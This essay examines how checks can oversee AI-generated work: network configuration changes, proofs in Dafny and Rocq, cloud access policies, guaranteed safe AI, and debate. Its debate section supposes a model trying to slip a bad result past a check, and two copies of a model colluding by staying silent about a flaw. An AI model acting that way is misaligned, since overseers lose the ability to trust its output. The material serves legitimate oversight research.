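Earlier success is evidence about a later change only if the two are alike. Even if all seven phases had carried the same risk, five successes would have shown very little, because if each phase had a 45% chance of failing, five in a row would still succeed about one time in 20. The sixth phase also differed in kind from at least some of the others. Xona Partners say that any change to how BGP routes enter OSPF in the core should count as high risk and be tested in a laboratory.

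An operator could easily make the same mistake with an AI agent by letting it skip approval after a long run of good changes. A hundred successful edits to access ports are weak evidence that the agent's first edit to a core routing filter will be correct.

A verifier might not have prevented the outage. A reachability check might have passed, since the extra routes led to valid destinations and most verifiers don't model a router's memory. A rule allowing only certain prefixes to pass from BGP into OSPF would have caught the deletion, but somebody would have had to write it first.

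The outage was worse because Rogers had made several changes in the same maintenance window. Engineers couldn't tell which one to undo, at first concentrated on the wrong routers, and took about 14 hours to find the cause. A verifier that checks each change separately would not flag the risk of making them all on one night.

Rogers has since adopted a new rating algorithm that would have classed the deletion as high risk, though it is easier to design a rule for a past outage than for a future one. Xona Partners welcome the algorithm but call it complex and say that its effectiveness can only be judged in use.

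### What operators let AI systems change

Operators that use language models in production mostly let them investigate and propose, and keep the authority to change the network elsewhere. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, survey such systems and define five levels of delegation:

| Level | Who decides | Examples from the survey |
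|---|---|---|
| C0 | People select and approve every substantive action | Alarm systems and some AI assistants |
| C1 | The system proposes, and a person approves each action | Most AI assistants that draft configurations |
| C2 | The system handles routine tasks within fixed limits and passes unusual cases to people | Google's B4, which steers traffic between data centres |
| C3 | The system acts across a broad scope without approval for each action | None of the survey's three types of language-model system |
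| C4 | The system governs itself within a declared area | None of the survey's three types of language-model system |

B4 is the clearest case of software that changes a live network without a person approving each change. It solves an optimisation problem with explicit goals rather than using a language model, and people decided in advance what it may adjust.

At Alibaba, the BiAn system uses language models to analyse monitoring data after a failure. It ranks the devices most likely to be at fault and explains the ranking, and engineers decide what to do. NetAssistant, a chatbot for diagnosing data-centre problems, has a similar role. It matches an engineer's question to a predefined procedure, runs the queries and returns the results.

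*Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Confucius had been in operation for two years and supported more than 60 applications. Confucius turns an engineer's request into a graph of steps, many of which call Meta's existing tools. According to Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, it verifies and validates the workflow before any step that may change the network. They place systems of this type between C1 and C2 because the agent may carry out approved procedures but can't grant itself permission for new ones.

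These accounts show that a check comes before a change, but not which changes go live on a passing check alone. ByteDance made emulation mandatory for critical changes, but that requirement leaves unclear whether a person must then approve the result. The evidence supports at most a general pattern in which automatic changes stay within limits that people set beforehand and new kinds of change go to a person.

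Zhang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the available evidence doesn't yet justify giving language-model agents end-to-end authority over live networks. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in running online services, notes that some server configuration scripts written by language models pass functional tests, but that this shows only that they work as scripts, not that they are safe to run in production.

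Most operators have less automation than Meta or Google. *Network Management Agent Concept* (2026), a draft document for internet engineers, puts typical operators at level 2 or 3 on a scale from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully autonomous). For many of them, the immediate question is whether to let a passing check replace a colleague's quick look at a routine edit.

### Should routine changes skip review?

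One argument for skipping review is that routine review may achieve little. Reviewers often give small edits only a cursory look, and they are poor at tracing effects through long files. Review also takes time, and the delay can be harmful if the change fixes a fault. Once AI agents propose most changes, requiring a person to approve each one could leave engineers approving hundreds a week, with even less attention for the dangerous ones. The leverage figures from repair loops don't include the time spent approving the result, because they are based only on prompt counts.

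A simple calculation shows when a review is worth its cost. Let m be the probability that a change is harmful even though it passed every check, d the probability that a reviewer notices, L the average loss from a harmful change and r the cost of a review, including delay. Review pays for itself if

```
m × d × L > r
```

Suppose one in 2,000 routine edits that pass verification is harmful, a reviewer catches 10% of the harmful ones, and each causes $1 million of damage. Reviewing an edit is then worth $50, which pays for well under an hour of an experienced engineer's time. For changes to a core routing filter, one in 200 might be harmful, a reviewer might catch 30% of those, and each might cause $10 million of damage, so a review would be worth $15,000. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two cases is probably real. Better verification lets fewer harmful changes through,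 which weakens the case for routine review, but only for faults that the specification covers.

The case against reducing human review of routine changes is that nobody can reliably identify them in advance. Under Rogers's rule for doing so, one of the most damaging changes in Canadian telecommunications received the least scrutiny. Checks also fail, as Facebook's audit tool did in 2021, and gaps in the specification allowed the outages that Beckett and Mahajan mention.

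Automation can also repeat a mistake across many routers. *A Reliable Network Management Workflow System at Scale* describes lessons from four years of running Netgram, a system that executes network management tasks as programs. The programs had few restrictions, and a faulty one could do severe damage, for instance by taking so much capacity out of service that the rest of the network became congested. A person making the same error by hand may notice it after the first few routers.

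A human reviewer might also have missed the faults. Rogers' audit missed the deletion, and if a specification omits something because nobody thought of it, the reviewer may not think of it either. Requiring approval for everything is therefore a weak answer to the objections. It seems better to have people review the decisions that checks depend on: what the specification requires, which kinds of change count as routine, and whether the differences a tool reports are acceptable. One approved specification can cover many later changes, so an hour spent reviewing it is likely to achieve more than an hour spent reading individual edits.

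A person should probably always review some kinds of change, whatever the agent's record, including changes to how routes pass between protocols, to the specification itself, and to the limits on what an agent may do. For everything else, a passing check plus automatic rollback may be enough if someone regularly examines a random sample of the changes that went through. Without the sample, the operator cannot estimate m.

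Where people still approve changes, they have to actually check them. *LLM4Net* (2026), a draft on using language models in network management, asks how to design human review as "a meaningful control step rather than a procedural confirmation". An operator can test whether review is meaningful by adding deliberately faulty changes to the review queue, blocking them from ever reaching a router, and counting how many the reviewers reject. If reviewers approve nearly all of them, the approval step adds delay and a signature but very little safety.

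## When does the same approach work for overseeing AI in other fields?

The approach works where an AI system's output has an exact meaning and people can state briefly what the output must do. Software often qualifies, at least for narrow properties such as never crashing, and so do the rules that control access to cloud data. A research report doesn't qualify as a whole, although programs can check parts of it. The hardest cases involve harm in the physical world, because a proof then needs a model of that world.

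The argument for supervising AI with checkers has three premises:

1. Checking an answer is cheaper than producing it.
2. The check is trustworthy, meaning that wrong answers rarely pass.
3. The specification captures what matters.

If all three premises are true, a weak overseer can supervise a much stronger generator. An engineer with a verifier doesn't need to trust a language model or know how it arrived at a route map, because the verifier rejects any route map that leaks A's routes, whoever wrote it. If the third premise is false, the test is still easy to run and reliable, but it checks the wrong thing.

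### Cheap checks on small models

Touchstone, a system that Masood and Nofal published in September 2026, tests the first two premises. Seven small language models answer each question. They have 1 to 8 billion parameters, so an operator can run them on its own machines without sending configurations or logs to another company. A short program checks the answer the models jointly favour, and Touchstone sends the question to GPT-5.5 if that answer looks unreliable.

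The check tests a necessary condition for correctness:

```
if y is a correct answer to question x, then y passes the check
```

An answer that fails this kind of check is wrong, but one that passes may be wrong too. For example, checking whether a number is even can rule out 7 as a multiple of ten, but not 12.

For intent translation, every location and prefix in the output must appear in the request, and the number of rules must roughly match the number of clauses. This catches an invented subnet but misses an output that swaps the destinations of two cities, since all the names are still there. The earlier proposal to stop agents from overwriting addresses given in a task is the same type of check. For conflict detection, the program looks for a location and prefix that the request describes as both reachable and unreachable.

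In log parsing, a model turns a line from a log file into a template by replacing the variable parts with wildcards. The check tests whether the template can regenerate the line. This check is weak because a template that is just one wildcard can regenerate any line.

Each of these three checks took between 28 and 49 lines of code, and a designer writes them once per task.

| Task | Wrong answers among those that passed the check | Touchstone's accuracy | GPT-5.5's accuracy | Questions sent to GPT-5.5 |
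|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict detection | 0.0% | 98.6% | 100% | 16% |
| Intent translation | 5.6% | 93.8% | 99.2% | 17% |
| Log parsing (HDFS) | 14.4% | 91.7% | 98.7% | 7% |
| Log parsing (OpenSSH) | 27.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 37% |
| Log parsing (Proxifier) | 30.0% | 87.7% | 91.7% | 42% |
| Telecom knowledge questions | No check available | 78.2% | 84.2% | 16% |

The log-parsing rates can't apply to the answers that Touchstone finally kept. On OpenSSH logs, Touchstone answered 63% of the questions itself. If 27.7% of those answers had been wrong, its accuracy could not have exceeded 82.5%. Touchstone also considers how far the seven models agree, which presumably screened out most of the bad templates that had passed.

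The telecom questions are multiple choice. The wrong options are as well formed as the right one, so a program can't tell them apart without knowing the answer. Combining seven models barely improved on the best single model, which scored 78.0%.

A strong check also helps little if the generator never produces a good answer. Masood and Nofal included eight programming tasks about routing and checked the answers by running the code on test cases. Together, the small models solved two of the eight, and Touchstone sent the other six to GPT-5.5.

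These results support the first premise only in a limited form. Testing a necessary condition takes very little effort, but meeting that condition may fall far short of correctness. The second premise depends on the generator as well as the check, since a weaker generator leaves more wrong answers among those that pass, as in the repair loops. An overseer who switches to another model would therefore have to measure the rate again.

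To measure it, Masood and Nofal needed questions with known answers. Those are easy to get for log lines, but nobody has an answer key for the problems scalable oversight is meant to handle, which are the ones people can't solve. A sound verifier doesn't need an answer key because its guarantee comes from a theorem, not a sample.

### A proof of very little

The third premise can fail in software. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a programmer can write "ensures" clauses that state what must be true of a piece of code's result, and the verifier tries to prove them. Without these clauses, the verifier still checks other things, such as whether the code always finishes, but it proves nothing about the result beyond its type.

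Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt an earlier system that writes Dafny programs, using Claude Opus 4.7, and ran it 1,640 times on short programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those:

- 94.7% had no "ensures" clause.
- 3.4% had one that didn't refer to anything in a separate specification.
- 1.9% had one that did.

A clause in the middle group can still be meaningful, so 1.9% isn't the share of worthwhile proofs. But for the large majority, "verified" was almost no evidence that the program did its task. The original system used tests to check that, so it would be a mistake to quote 99.1% as a measure of correctness.

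A clause that does refer to the specification can still be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues describe a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification accepts any result that isn't negative, so the proof succeeds even though the program returns 0 when given 5, 3 and 7.

Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any program whose proof doesn't refer to the specification. On two sets of tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the programs it verified still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are the most likely cause, though they point out that a failed test doesn't prove that the specification was weak.

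They recommend testing the specification as well as the program. Post2Exe, a method from another research group, runs the specification on outputs known to be wrong and checks whether it accepts any. It would find that the specification accepts 0 as a correct answer for 5, 3 and 7. A network operator could similarly give the verifier a configuration known to leak routes and confirm that it reports a violation.

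### Four conditions for transfer

Network configuration has four features that make the three premises more likely to hold, or that limit the damage when they don't.

Configuration files have a *formal meaning*, so a program can work out what they do. A useful *specification is shorter than the files*, so a person can read it carefully even when the files are too long to read. Failures come with *local counterexamples*, such as one route and one route map, which a person can judge and a model can often repair. *Deployment is mostly reversible*, so an error that gets past the checks need not be permanent.

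| Field | Formal meaning | Short specification | Local counterexamples | Reversible deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network configuration | Yes, apart from differences between vendors | Often, for one property or one change | Yes, with modular checks | Mostly |
| Software that must not crash | Yes, given a model of the processor and operating system | Yes | Yes, an input that causes a crash | Partly, because users install patches late |
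| Software that must give correct results | Yes | Sometimes, if a written standard exists | Yes, an input with the wrong output | Partly |
| Cloud access policies | Yes | For bans, but rarely for "only the access people need" | Yes, a single request | The policy, but not a data leak |
| A research report | No | No | For some factual errors | The text, but not decisions based on it |

### What the 123-library proofs cover

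The approach has advanced most in software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models. It doesn't matter if a model makes things up, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the checker is a small program that has itself been verified. This setup is close to an ideal case of the first two premises.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem presented a large-scale example of this approach. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Work of this kind used to take experts years, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this project took a few weeks.

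The specifications came from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs and check for crashes, so nobody had to invent a specification for each library. Claude turned the requirement that the program not crash on the tested inputs into a requirement that it not crash on any input under 64 MB. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

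OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A typical program of 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines. The core of Rocq, an established proof checker, checks the proofs, so nobody has to review more text than a person could read.

The guarantee has definite limits:

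| The proofs cover | They leave out |
|---|---|
| 239 entry points that the fuzz tests use | Other ways of calling the same libraries |
| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Programs with a single thread and all their code in one file | Several threads at once, and code loaded while the program runs |
| A model of Linux on RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory | Faulty hardware and other processor families |
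| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong results that trigger none of these |

Other researchers are working on the processor limit. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for a complete Linux program on x86, a processor family that is much more common than RISC-V but harder to model. Both projects verify compiled code, so their proofs don't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

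The last row of the table matters most for oversight. A library that exits immediately without doing anything never crashes, just as three routers that reject every route never carry transit traffic. Claude patched bugs during the project, and a patch that made a library refuse unusual but valid files would also prevent crashes. There is no sign that this happened, but the no-crash property wouldn't rule it out.

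Checking such a property misses many serious faults. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers cases where software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. These bugs rarely cause failures that automated tools detect. For example, a program can run smoothly while showing one customer another customer's invoice.

Richer specifications are possible where somebody has already written down the correct behaviour. OpenNET mentions a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression tool, follows the published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it matches a formal description of Python's behaviour. To test that description, the researchers ran 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the remaining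 cases, about 850, were known edge cases. Network researchers similarly compare a verifier's model with real router software.

Google DeepMind went further with libsignal, the main implementation of the encryption protocol behind the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs of several security properties, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor executes instructions.

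That is 250 lines of proof for every trusted line, which strongly supports the first premise. But at 100 lines an hour, one careful reader would still need 260 hours to read 26,000 lines. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the system accepts only proofs that match the approved version, so people can focus on the specifications, which the proof checker can't judge.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, reach a similar conclusion about the field in general. As proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Their employer sells verification services, so it benefits if readers conclude that they need experts. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but isn't reassured to hear that a system is "formally verified", because people use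 the phrase for very different things. That caution seems right given the results from Dafny.

### Cloud access policies

In Amazon's cloud, a request to read or change a file goes through if some rule in the access policies allows it and no rule denies it, whatever the order of the rules. A simplified policy might look like this:

```
allow   payroll-app   to read   payroll/*
allow   auditors      to read   payroll/*
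deny    everyone      to read   payroll/drafts/*
```

Suppose the specification is that nobody outside the company can read payroll files. An SMT solver can look for a request that the policy permits and the specification forbids. If a language model had written "everyone" instead of "auditors" in the second line, the solver might return an outsider's request to read payroll/march.csv. A manager with no technical training could see the problem.

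This case is easier than networking in some ways. The checker doesn't have to model routing protocols, stable states or link failures, or deal with first-match ordering, which caused many of the earlier problems. It does need every policy that applies to a request, because several can apply at once.

The specification is harder to write. Bans are short and easy to write, but companies also want each person to have only the access that their work requires. The required access depends on each person's job and changes whenever someone moves to another team. Employees complain quickly when they can't open a file but rarely complain about having access they don't need, so a generator that learned from complaints alone would drift towards policies that grant too much access.

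An operator can restore an old policy in seconds, but doing so doesn't retrieve a salary file that someone copied in the meantime.

Having a precise check also doesn't make the task easy for a model, as the *CloudFix* repair experiments showed.

### A research report

When an AI system writes a report on whether a drug works, there is no formal definition of a correct report to check it against. "A fair account of the evidence" is a short description, but a program can't evaluate whether a report meets it.

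A program can test some necessary conditions. It can confirm that the 40 studies in the report exist, that each quotation appears word for word in its source, and that the percentages match the published tables. It can also rerun the statistical analysis. These checks are useful because a failure is definite and easy to fix, and because they free a human reader to concentrate on other things.

But a report could pass all of these checks and still leave out the five studies in which patients got worse. It could also cite every study and give too much weight to a small, badly designed one. A reader has to know the field to notice either problem, much as a model needs to know the answers to the telecom questions. The share of bad reports that pass would also be hard to measure, because experts would disagree about which reports are bad.

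The same problem affects business plans, legal advice and many other tasks that companies would like to hand over to AI. In each, mistakes would probably do the most harm in the parts that a program can't check.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want mathematical guarantees about AI systems that act in the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced from three components. All three have counterparts in network verification:

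| Component | What it does | Counterpart in networking |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the system could affect its environment | The model of routing, including link failures and outside announcements |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | The no-transit policy |
| Verifier | Shows that the system meets the specification in the world model | Minesweeper or Lightyear |

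The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model has to include every future effect that is relevant to the specification, but it can leave out other effects. Where possible, it should err on the side of including too much. Minesweeper does this by letting provider A announce any route, including routes that A would never announce in practice.

The main criticism is that nobody can build such models for the dangers that matter most. Verifiers' models of routing protocols contain errors even though engineers designed those protocols and wrote down the rules, and biology has no rules written by a designer to work from.

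*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the onboard software wouldn't make it malfunction, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes around 20% of the failure risk to software. If that is right, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

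Dickson's second example is a machine that makes DNA to order. To prove that a given sequence is harmless, a verifier would need to predict its effects in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus might take years to cause harm. The verifier would also need detailed data about the body's initial state, which nobody can collect.

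In other cases, the right specification is unclear. Whether an AI system's answer spreads misinformation depends on who repeats it and where. Even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context.

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same objection about DNA more bluntly. The speaker says the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

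A commenter on Dickson's essay replies that he attacks a stronger claim than researchers made. They had proposed narrower guarantees, such as a DNA machine that provably can't make certain pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. These guarantees don't require simulating a human body. A program can compare each DNA order with a list of forbidden sequences, and researchers could prove that the DNA machine never skips the comparison.

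This reply seems right about what is provable, but it gives up part of the third premise. A list covers only known pathogens, whereas one of the main fears about advanced AI is that it could help someone design a new one. The two sides are partly arguing about different specifications. A list is easy to check against but leaves out much of the danger, and nobody can write down the specification that would cover it.

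Max Tegmark, a physicist who supports the programme, argues in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds, just as companies can't sell drugs without them. The comparison doesn't quite support a demand for proofs, because drug companies get their numbers from trials on patients, which produce estimates. Dickson doesn't object to rough estimates of how often AI systems fail, only to calling them guarantees.

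Tegmark also describes a way to avoid modelling the physical world. His group trained a neural network to add numbers, used an automated method to turn what it had learned into Python code, and proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. The proof covers only the code, so the code has to run in place of the network.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a later research agenda, includes this idea and notes its limits. A physicist can usually write a program that steers a rocket, but not one that recognises their mother the way they do. Some learned abilities may not be expressible as a short program. The agenda also lists building large systems from small verified parts, as Lightyear does for networks, and world models with formal guarantees, though it says sound models of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

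The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports verified tools but denies that they are a substitute for other safety work. It argues that developers who restricted themselves to such tools couldn't compete with those who build general-purpose AI.

The proofs of late 2026 are relevant to only part of this dispute. They show that AI can write proofs on a scale that was out of reach in 2024, which helps wherever a good model of the system already exists. But Dickson doubted whether AI would improve the models themselves in time. Processors and file formats come with written definitions, so success with them is weak evidence that AI could model viruses or public opinion.

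### Debate and critique

When nobody can write a specification, researchers propose using AI systems to help people judge the work. In AI-assisted critique, one model lists possible faults in another model's output, and a person decides which are real. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and criticise each other's arguments, and a person picks the winner. Researchers hope that someone who couldn't have produced the answer can still recognise a flaw when a model points it out.

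When two models debate the drug report, one might claim that it exaggerates the drug's benefit, and the other might defend it by citing a study. The first might then reply that the study's patients were much younger than the people who would take the drug. The disagreement now depends on one table, which the judge can read in five minutes. At its best, a debate produces something like a local counterexample without a formal specification.

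Unlike a proof, which covers every case in the formal model, a debate covers only the points that the debaters raise. If a critic finds nothing, the work may be sound, or the critic may have missed a fault, as both language models did when they reviewed defective network evidence.

A proof checker's verdict also doesn't depend on how persuasive the generator is. A human judging a debate may prefer the more fluent side, and this risk probably grows as models get better at arguing. Finally, a sound check works even if the generator is trying to get a bad result through, while a debate needs at least one side that is able and willing to expose the flaw. Two copies of the same model may both miss it, or both may benefit from not mentioning it.

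Critique is more reliable when someone can test what the critic says. Anthropic tried four ways of having language models find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best. When a model reports such a bug, an engineer can often run the program to see whether it misbehaves. There is no such test for the claim that a report gives too much weight to one study.

This suggests using critique on the part of a verified system that a proof can't check. A second model could search the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs for a definition that is too weak. To support an objection, it would have to supply a program that satisfies the definition but exposes private messages. The proof checker could confirm that the program satisfies the definition, and a person would only have to decide whether such a program is acceptable.
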